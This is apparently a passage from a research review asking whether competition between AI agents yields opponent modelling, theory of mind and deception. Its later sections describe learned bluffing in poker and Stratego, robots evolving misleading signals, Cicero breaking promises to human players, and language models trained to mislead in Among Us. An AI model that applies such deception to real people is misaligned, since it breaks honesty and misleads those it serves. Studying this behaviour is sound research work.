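| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
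| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as a random network, but slower learning |

On the three tasks where hide-and-seek helped, the agents learned faster and ended with a higher reward. But the differences were small, and most of the results come from only three training runs.

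The shelter result is the most surprising. Hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, yet a network that had never seen a box learned the new task faster. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", so that further training could not easily separate the useful parts. For example, a hider's way of moving boxes might depend on having seekers to hide from. They think the network succeeded on three tasks by reusing its way of representing the world, and that doing well on the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

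"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tested agents from each stage of the hide-and-seek sequence. Memory, measured by the navigation tasks, improved as training went on. Performance on the two building tasks had no relation to the stage an agent had reached, so the later strategies did not make the agents better builders in general.

Other agents kept some of their ability when their rivals were removed. Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers could stay upright in wind, and the clams that Leibo and colleagues trained in crowds could still find the best feeding spots alone. But neither test was nearly as different from the original task as mathematics is from poker.

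### From poker to mathematics

In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues found much broader transfer. They trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker, then tested them on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The training included no problems of this kind.

For comparison, other copies of each model learned by imitation from 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores, in percent, were:

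| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

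To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to check 290 games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems for three patterns of reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, and "pattern recognition" appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

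The labels may make games and mathematics look more alike than they are. In one example of pattern recognition, a poker player notices that an opponent who held the king twice probably has strong cards or bluffs a lot. In the mathematical example, the model notices that the sum of three consecutive integers is always divisible by three. These have little in common, and the second doesn't involve understanding a rival. Case analysis is a more convincing example, since listing the consequences of folding and calling is quite similar to checking the possible values of an unknown.

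### Smaller gains in later tests

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had less success with SPIRAL. In *Stratagem*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's official code, and the model's average score on the same eight sets of questions rose from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original gain. About half of the smaller gain came from a single maths test, while the score on another, AMC-23, fell from 50% to 45%. They were proposing a rival method and used two processors rather than eight, so SPIRAL may not have performed at its best in their test.

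Their own method changes what the model learns from each game. If *A* measures how much better a player did than expected, training uses

*A* × φ + 0.2 × ψ

instead of *A* alone. Here φ is GPT-4's rating of how abstract the player's reasoning was, from 0 to 1, and ψ is its rating of how the reasoning developed during the game, from −1 to 1. The average rose to 43.3. A reward for winning alone gives as much credit to "King beats Queen" as to a calculation that would work elsewhere. The extra improvement came from the judge's preferences and not from tougher opponents.

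*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested SPIRAL on a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason well. The model's average score on seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8, and nearly all of the increase came from two maths tests.

Li and colleagues, who wrote new games for self-play, tested whether games were better training material than ordinary problems. They trained small models to imitate a larger one as it either played SPIRAL's three games or solved ordinary logic and mathematics problems, with the same amount of text in each case. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 45.5 to 60.6 with the games and to 60.8 with the ordinary problems. The score of Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different family, fell from 43.1 to 42.7 with the games but rose to 53.7 with the ordinary problems.

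Self-play on SPIRAL's games then added 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.2 and 1.1 for three other models. This suggests that competition itself contributes less than the original gain of 10.5 points implies. However, this is not a direct replication, because the imitation stage may have left self-play less to improve.

### Did the games create the ability?

The main alternative explanation is that games draw out abilities the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more likely to produce behaviour already within its reach, and creation as expanding the range of behaviour it can reach.

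Some of SPIRAL's results point towards elicitation. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together, although a three-card game can't contain much mathematics. SPIRAL also tested its models in six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. The base model won 18.7% of the time on average, and self-play on the three training games raised this to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model without this training won 57.6%. At tic-tac-toe and poker, the base model did worse than random play, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer.

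But learning the answer format can't be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base imitate the moves without the written reasoning, its average fell from 45.5 to 28.8.

A more direct test is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

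Suppose that training raises *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 5% to 60%. With 32 attempts, the untrained model would already have solved the problem 81% of the time, so the higher single-attempt score doesn't show that the model learned something new. If *p* was zero before training, extra attempts would not have helped, and any success after training is a new ability.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to models trained on problems with checkable answers. The base models already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning. The trained models found correct answers more reliably, but they could no longer solve some problems that the base models could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this might happen. If none of a model's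 attempts at a problem succeeds, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Self-play avoids this difficulty within a game, but not on a maths problem the model never solves.

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce new skills by combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one in which models first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately, without ever seeing *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the functions and to use the same approach in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar effect when models had to combine remembered facts with facts in the question, but only if they had first mastered each skill on its own. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still debate how far such training expands what a model can do.

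Puzzles provide the best evidence that practice outside mathematics can extend a model's mathematical range. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics at this stage. The share of very hard maths problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts went from 16% to 36%, in three steps:

1. Imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised it to 23%.
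2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised it to 29%, though the model also became much less likely to try out a guess or backtrack.
3. Rewarding unusual correct solutions during reinforcement learning, which restored some of this flexibility, raised it to 36%.

Even this doesn't settle the question, because an ability that looks new may have been present but rare. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of solving it in 32 attempts. The model in this experiment had also learned its mathematics beforehand, and the puzzles probably improved how it searched for and checked answers.

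Test scores can also mislead. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when its rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to data contamination, in which a model may have seen the test questions in its original training data. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model's reasoning scores did not improve, so rewards unrelated to good play were apparently not enough to raise them.

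A better control would be to train copies of one model on the same games, giving some the real results and others randomly chosen winners. Researchers would then give the original and every copy thousands of attempts at hard problems written after the original was trained. If the copies trained on real results solved problems that neither the original nor the other copies solved, the games would have created a new ability. If the original eventually solved them too, the games would only have made success more likely.

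This difficulty does not apply to the hide-and-seek agents, whose networks started out random and had no earlier knowledge to draw out. They are therefore better evidence of what competition can create, but their skills transferred only weakly to other tasks.

### Does there have to be an opponent?

Self-play may have done better than imitation in SPIRAL because it is a form of reinforcement learning, rather than because it is competitive. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models and found that those trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than those trained by imitation. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on arcade games improved a model's mathematics, while imitation on data from one of the games, Snake, made its mathematics worse.

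Comparing self-play with training against a fixed opponent is more informative, because both use reinforcement learning. In SPIRAL, the model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Yuan and colleagues found that an agent trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe expert became better at tic-tac-toe than a self-play agent but worse at Connect Four. Their poker agent trained this way scored zero on every other game. They tested these agents only on games, so their results do not show that self-play helps more with mathematics.

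Training against an opponent that learns therefore seems to work better than training against one that doesn't. But training against a fixed opponent is a poor proxy for training without opponents, because the agent can learn to exploit that opponent's particular habits, which doesn't help with a new puzzle.

Models can also learn transferable skills from games without a rival. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 single-player tasks, such as navigation and survival games, and trained other copies on mathematics or programming. On a separate collection of reasoning problems, the model scored 63.5% after games, 62.3% after mathematics, 59.0% after programming and 56.0% with no extra training. The advantage over mathematics is small, and results on a harder maths test and a programming test were inconclusive.

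Abilities learned through cooperation can also carry over to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained one agent on Mini Hanabi, a card game in which players share a score and give each other hints. Working alone on the seven reasoning tests, this agent averaged 62.1%, compared with 61.4% for the poker agent, 63.5% for the tic-tac-toe agent and 60.7% for the original model.

Competition may have more effect on social tasks. When Yuan and colleagues put their agents into a system where models debate the answer to a question, the tic-tac-toe agent averaged 75.0% and the poker agent 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for the Hanabi agent and 72.5% for the original model. In a system where models cooperate, the poker and Hanabi agents both averaged 81.5%. These differences are too small to show that competition teaches a distinct social skill. A stronger test would be to train one group of agents on contests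 and another on single-player puzzles that require the same reasoning, with equal practice, and compare them on both mathematics and debate.

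## Do competing agents come to model one another?

If competition teaches a distinct social skill, it is most likely the ability to anticipate what a particular rival will do, which is central to Humphrey's theory. The evidence that artificial agents learn this skill is patchy. They learn to adjust to their current opponent when training rewards it, but many contests do not. Researchers have also found information about other players inside trained networks, but have seldom shown that the networks use it.

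### A ladder of modelling

An agent can do well against clever rivals while knowing very little about them. The possibilities form a rough ladder, and each needs different evidence:

| What the agent has | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An unexploitable strategy | Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random | Opponents trained specifically to beat the agent cannot do so |
| A reaction to a rival's habits | Copying the rival's last move | The agent plays differently against different rivals in otherwise identical situations |
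| An opponent model | Expecting this rival to fold under pressure, and betting accordingly | Changing the information inside the agent changes its moves to match |
| Theory of mind | Expecting a rival to search where it last saw the food, although the food has moved | The agent copes with new cases in which the rival's beliefs are false, and no simpler cue explains its success |

An opponent model has to contain some expectation about the rival that affects what the agent does. An agent that copies its rival's last move doesn't have one, because it reacts without predicting anything. As Byrne's account implies, the Machiavellian hypothesis depends more on opponent models than on theory of mind.

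### When a rival isn't worth knowing

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the first player chooses heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first player's average payoff is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

When *p* is ½, this is zero whatever *q* is. A player who tosses a fair coin therefore breaks even on average, including against an opponent who knows the strategy, and needs no information about that opponent.

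Suppose the second player chooses heads 70% of the time. A first player who notices can choose heads every time and earn 0.4 points per round on average. But the second player may then switch to tails and win every round.

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has equilibrium strategies that guarantee a certain average result against any rival. In poker, such a strategy even includes bluffing, at rates that don't depend on the opponent. If both players use equilibrium strategies, neither can gain by studying the other.

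As rivals approach the equilibrium, they have fewer habits to exploit, so modelling them becomes less valuable, whereas the Machiavellian dynamic needs it to become more valuable. In a game as large as Go, programs remain exploitable long after they surpass human players, so modelling them can still help. But an agent in self-play can learn a policy that responds well to its own style without learning to tell opponents apart.

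### What makes modelling pay

Agents have more reason to model their rivals when those rivals have exploitable habits and differ enough that no single response works against all of them. Repeated meetings also help, because an agent needs time to learn about a rival and then benefit from what it has learned.

When motives are mixed, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result. In the snowdrift game, the best move depends on what the partner does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that lasting relationships could start an arms race, because reciprocity creates an opportunity to cheat selectively. Agents then benefit from detecting cheats, which gives cheats a reason to evade detection.

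*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these conditions in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program used five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers didn't tell the agent which opponent it was facing.

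Their explanation of what happened has three steps, which they also tested separately:

1. An agent that trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent's strategy from its moves, and found the best response within a single game.

2. This adaptability made the agent vulnerable. When the researchers froze it and trained a new agent against it, the newcomer learned extortion: it exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms.

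3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

The learners ended up cooperating when they trained against the full mixture of opponents, but defecting when they trained only against another learner. More surprisingly, they also defected when the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each game. These agents had better information about their opponents, but they no longer needed to work out during play whom they were facing, so their opponents had less opportunity to influence them.

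This is good evidence that varied opponents teach agents to adjust to individuals, but it is less clear that competition produced opponent models. One of the two learning methods plans ahead using a network that predicts the course of the game, including the other player's moves, so its opponent model was built in. The other, a standard method without this component, gave similar results, but the only evidence for what those agents learned is their behaviour.

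### Shaping how a rival learns

A more ambitious kind of modelling is to anticipate how a rival will change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a method called LOLA to do this. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the adjustable settings of two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total reward each agent can expect. An ordinary learner changes *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), as if its rival were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

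*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where Δ*θ*₂ is the rival's next learning step, a small change in whatever direction most increases *V*₂. That direction depends on *θ*₁, so the LOLA agent can influence what its rival learns by changing its own behaviour. For example, retaliating against defection makes defection less rewarding, and the rival learns to do it less.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2:

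| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA against an agent that expects a LOLA rival | −1.14 | −1.17 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents earned more when they modelled how their rival learns, a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Modelling a rival that was itself using LOLA brought no further benefit, so at least in this game, agents had no incentive to add further levels of modelling.

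In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on the fair-coin strategy in almost every run, while ordinary learners with the same information never did. This strategy has the same expected payoff against any rival, but the LOLA agents reached it by modelling their rival's learning. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting its rival now would leave it open to exploitation after the rival's next learning step.

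These agents had an unrealistic advantage because they could read their rival's settings directly. In a harder game, two agents collected coloured coins, and an agent lost two points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with direct access to each other's settings took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its moves, the share fell to around 60%. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

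LOLA also assumes that every rival is an ordinary learner, even when the rival is another LOLA agent, which *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant". The method shows that a model of a rival can be valuable, but because the programmers supplied that model, it does not show that competition would lead agents to develop one.

### Inside the Capture the Flag agents

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, looked for knowledge that agents had learned without anyone building it in. They trained a population of 30 agents, each with its own policy, to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The agents played in teams of two on randomly generated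 maps, with teammates and opponents of similar skill, and saw only the pixels on their own screens.

After about 450,000 games, the agents were better than strong human players. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

The researchers then examined what information the agents' networks contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to different times in the past, present and future, for a total of 200. For each question, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activity.

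Many of the probes worked. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Information about tagging and teammates appeared later in training than information about bases and flags.

The agents had therefore learned to track some of what other players were doing, although nothing in their training required them to answer these questions. But the questions were about the state of the game, not the habits of a particular opponent. An agent can register that an opponent has its flag without having learned which escape route that opponent tends to take.

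The clearest example of opponent modelling in this research came from two professional games testers, who played repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. They mapped the agents' favourite routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed from game to game, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours. On the fixed map, the agents evidently did not adapt enough to stop opponents who had learned their habits.

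### Information that a network doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. For example, an agent might store its opponent's recent moves, and a probe could decode the opponent's habits from them even if the agent never does.

To test whether information about the opponent affects an agent's play, researchers can change the part of the network's activity that carries it, leave the rest alone, and check whether the agent plays as if it faced a different opponent. They might add to this activity, remove it, or hold it at a fixed value. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this last method clamping.

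In a repeated game, the effects of an intervention can build up, because one changed move alters the opponent's reply and all later play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, point out that a test of a single decision could miss this, so they let games continue after intervening. Their language models exchanged short messages before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. In two of the models, the researchers removed the part of the internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. Both models then switched between cooperating and defecting more often, which shows that this information had affected their play, although it was about messages rather than the partner's habits.

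In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for information about opponents inside three language models playing repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player has a hidden identity. Probes could usually recover hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, more accurately than the models stated them when asked.

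Some of these results are less impressive than they sound, because a simple classifier given only the information in the prompt recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well. That task takes little more than counting moves. When identifying the opponent's type required more complicated inference, the classifier stayed near chance, so in those cases the models' networks had done some of the inference.

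The interventions had limited effects. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards a different opponent strategy, play in the repeated games moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model's result was close to chance. A weak effect is hard to interpret by itself, because the pattern of activity that works best for a probe may not be the one the network uses.

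Comparing payoffs avoids this problem. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the opponent strategy that the probe recovered. The models contained useful information about their opponents but mostly failed to act on it.

An agent may also play well without an opponent model. In one comparison, the larger models chose the best response most often in the games where probes identified the opponent's type least accurately. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked directly from past moves and payoffs, although the prompts in these games also contained different information.

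None of these language models learned its skills by competing in the games. To find out what competition adds, researchers could train some agents against varied opponents and others against copies of themselves. They could then replace an agent's information about one opponent with information about a second opponent mid-game. If the agent had an opponent model, its play should change to suit the second opponent.

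Researchers could also check whether the information helps the agent win. *RevengeBench* (2026) has a suitable design, in which an agent prepares a strategy with no information about its opponent, with a reconstruction of the opponent's program, or with the actual program.

### An observer that never competed

The best evidence of something like theory of mind comes from a network that did not compete with other agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained the network to watch other agents collect objects in small grid worlds and predict their next actions. One part of the network summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make predictions.

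They tested it with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then Anne moves it. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief expects her to look in the original place.

In the grid version, an agent saw the object it wanted but had to visit another square first. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agents could see only two squares in each direction. A swap in view made them much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position, but a swap out of view made no difference to their next move.

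The observer could see the whole grid, so it always had the true positions. It still predicted that agents would respond to swaps they could see and mostly ignore the others, although it distinguished the two less sharply than it should have. It made similar predictions even when its training had included no swaps.

Learning to predict others was enough to produce this kind of ability, so competition is not necessary for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues considered it an important next step to put such a network inside agents that have to act. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this with agents that cooperate in the cooking game Overcooked. Its network recognises intentions such as fetching an onion, but the designers chose the list of intentions and supplied the correct answers during training.

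### Theory of mind or shortcuts?

Aru, Labash and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that shortcuts could explain many apparent successes in this field, because the tasks are too narrow. They recommend more open-ended environments.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' test is open to this objection. Their agents could see everything within a fixed distance, so the observer might have learned only that agents ignore distant changes, without representing what they saw or believed. In the same study, agents differed in how far they could see, and the observer inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour. The observer therefore wasn't applying one distance to every agent, but it could still have been using a distance rule that it adjusted for each one. A harder test would add screens that hide nearby objects.

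Shortcuts can also affect how language models judge other players. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play a small version of the party game Mafia, in which a villager must decide which of two other players is the culprit. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. But detectives, who know the culprit's identity, had an advantage of 7.1 percentage points when they spoke last, even though speaking order is unrelated to who is guilty.

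One response to the objection is to search for shortcuts in advance. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) checks sets of theory-of-mind problems by asking a language model to find simple rules that give the right answers, and by measuring whether particular words give the answers away. Language models found about 80% of the simple shortcuts, so the check can miss some. The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved theory of mind and that the improvement held up on other tests, whereas *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for small models. Both studies trained models on test problems rather than in contests.

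Another response is that an agent may need only a good enough shortcut. Primatologists have similarly argued over whether apes read minds or only behaviour. A rule that predicts rivals accurately helps an agent outwit them whether or not it represents their beliefs, so the important question for the Machiavellian hypothesis is how widely the rule works. Rivals should help answer that question, because they gain by finding situations where the rule fails. But competition doesn't expose every weakness, as shown by KataGo's long-standing trouble with rings of stones.

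## Which agents learned to deceive their opponents?

Through competition, artificial agents have learned to mislead their rivals in card games, board games and simulated foraging, and some language models have become better at getting innocent players blamed. However, many of the best-known examples of AI deception come from models that never trained against an opponent. A model playing a murderer in a party game may lie fluently because the prompt gives it that role and its training text contained many human lies. This is prompted deception, whereas learned deception is produced or strengthened by training on the outcomes of contests. Only learned deception can show that competition creates the ability to deceive, as the Machiavellian hypothesis predicts. Whether primatologists would call any of this behaviour tactical deception is a separate question.

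### The arithmetic of a bluff

Bluffing can follow from the payoffs of a game rather than from psychology. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn worked out the best strategies for a game with three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. SPIRAL later used this game to train language models.

Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws a card. The first player can pass or bet another unit. If the first player passes, the second can also pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins the pot. A player facing a bet can fold, giving up the pot, or call, matching the bet and comparing cards.

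If the first player has passed, the second player should always bet with a 3. Betting with a 2 is pointless, because a rival with a 1 will fold and a rival with a 3 will call. A player with a 1 will lose if the cards are compared, so the only way to win is to bet and hope that a rival with a 2 folds.

Let *b* be the probability that the second player bets a 1, and *c* the probability that the first player calls with a 2. For simplicity, assume that the first player always passes at the start. Betting then changes the result in three of the six equally likely deals:

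- If the second player has a 3 and the first a 2, a call earns the second player one extra unit. The average gain is *c*.
- If the second player has a 1 and the first a 3, the first player calls and the bluff loses one extra unit. The average gain is −*b*.
- If the second player has a 1 and the first a 2, a successful bluff turns a loss of one unit into a profit of one, while a call makes the loss one unit larger. The average gain is *b*[2(1 − *c*) − *c*].

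Averaged over all six deals, the second player gains (*b* + *c* − 3*bc*)/6 units per hand compared with never betting. The table shows what this means for three ways of playing:

| How often the second player bets a 1 | If the first player always folds a 2 | If the first player always calls with a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | +1/6 |
| One time in three | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Always | +1/6 | −1/6 |

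Bluffing one time in three is the only choice that guarantees a gain of 1/18. Kuhn showed that it is part of the second player's single best strategy for the full game. Billingham points out in *Bluffing and exploitation* that players who instead react to each other's habits can cycle between bluffing too much and too little.

The second player should bluff with probability *B*/(2*A* + *B*), where *A* is the ante and *B* is the bet. This probability rises towards one half as the bet approaches twice the ante, and from that point bluffing no longer brings any gain. The first player can also mislead by passing with a 3, which hides the card's strength.

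Since none of this requires any information about the opponent, learned bluffing is weak evidence of social intelligence.

### Poker and Stratego

Programs trained by self-play can find misleading strategies without anyone teaching them to bluff. Libratus, a program for two-player poker, beat champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", bets that are unusually large compared with the pot. According to Dharna and colleagues, top players did not use such bets at the time. An overbet can be a bluff or a sign of a strong hand, and a player who uses it for both leaves the opponent guessing. Libratus had no human strategy to copy, so it must have learned this behaviour.

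Stratego involves far more hidden information than Texas hold'em poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights another piece. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, while Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. A program from a multimillion-dollar industrial project in 2022 fell short of the best human players.

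*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego agent that trained on 163 million games against itself. The training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

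Ataraxos chooses a move in three steps:

1. A network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be and generates many possible arrangements.
2. The program plays out each candidate move under these arrangements to estimate how well it works.
3. It raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks one at random according to these probabilities.

The randomness makes it harder for an opponent to infer a piece's rank from its moves. During training, Sokota and colleagues penalised the network for becoming too predictable and relaxed the penalty gradually. When they relaxed it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

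The evidence that Ataraxos learned to deceive is indirect, because its evaluation measured how often it won, not how often it bluffed. The evidence is stronger for Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces per player in which good play requires more bluffing and "sandbagging" (hiding strength). A version of Ataraxos trained for Barrage won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players, each a two-time world champion.

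Ataraxos deceived its opponents without studying them. It learned to estimate hidden pieces by playing against itself, and it did not adapt to Niemeijer, who knew it would not and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. An agent can therefore learn through competition to keep a champion uncertain without modeling that champion.

### Robots that learned to hide their food

In poker and Stratego, the rules determine what players keep secret. In two experiments with simulated robots, the robots started with no secrets and no meaningful signals. Their behaviour evolved, so no individual learned during its lifetime. This report still counts their deception as learned because selection on the results of competition produced it.

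In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. It gained a point for each unit of time near food and lost one for each unit near poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot could also switch on a blue light visible to the others.

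The population contained 100 groups and evolved for 500 generations from random starting behaviour. The researchers selected either the best individuals or the best groups, and filled each group with either identical or unrelated robots. Useful signals evolved in three of the four combinations. For example, robots lit up near the food and others came to them. These groups collected more food than groups whose blue lights the researchers had disabled.

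When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they instead tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of 20 repetitions, the light still attracted other robots, and the groups did worse than groups with no lights at all. The robots had the same bodies and the same kind of network in all four combinations, which is good evidence that a conflict of interests caused the deception.

In a follow-up, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined how unrelated robots came to conceal food:

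1. At first, the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the blue light came from that area. Robots evolved to approach it, and the light gave away most about the food's location in generation 16.

2. A robot that lit up while feeding now attracted competitors. Selection favoured robots that kept dark near food, and the information in the light fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

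3. As the light became less informative, robots were less attracted to it. Lighting up near food therefore did less harm, and selection against it weakened. Mutations kept producing robots that gave the food away, and the population settled at a low level of information.

This is why the signal never vanished. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. The robots then lit up a third less often near food, but the light still revealed as much as before because more of them had found the food.

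The false signals of 2007 probably depended on the same history. The light was worth faking because it had once been a reliable guide to food. This fits McNally and Jackson's argument that deception depends on trust.

The robots also needed very little intelligence to deceive. In the 2007 experiment, each had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for movement and one for the light. Because deception can evolve in a network with only 30 connections, it is weak evidence of how clever an agent has become.

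### Cicero's broken promises

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can promise support and fail to provide it. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played the game with people and negotiated through written messages. Its developers trained it to be honest, but other researchers later showed that it had misled players.

Cicero's deception is hard to classify as either learned or prompted. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning trained the part of Cicero that chose moves, and that this part did not use dialogue. A separate component, trained on human games, wrote messages to match the intended moves. Winning therefore didn't directly reward Cicero for writing more misleading messages.

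Cicero can still break promises. A message can match its plan when sent, then become false when the program finds a better move. Training each message to be honest does not prevent this, because nothing commits the program to the plan it described. Cicero is therefore better evidence that a strategic agent can mislead people without learning to lie than that competition teaches lying.

### Training language models to mislead

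Social deduction games test spoken deception more directly. A few players have a secret hostile role, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Sarkar and colleagues trained language models to play a text version of one such game, Among Us, with four crewmates and one imposter. Crewmates do tasks in different rooms while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes.

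A reward for winning gives the model little information about which sentences helped. The researchers therefore asked each living crewmate, before the discussion and after every message, whom it would vote for. Let *B* be the sum of the probabilities that they give to the real imposter. A crewmate's reward for a message was

*r* = *B* after the message − *B* before it

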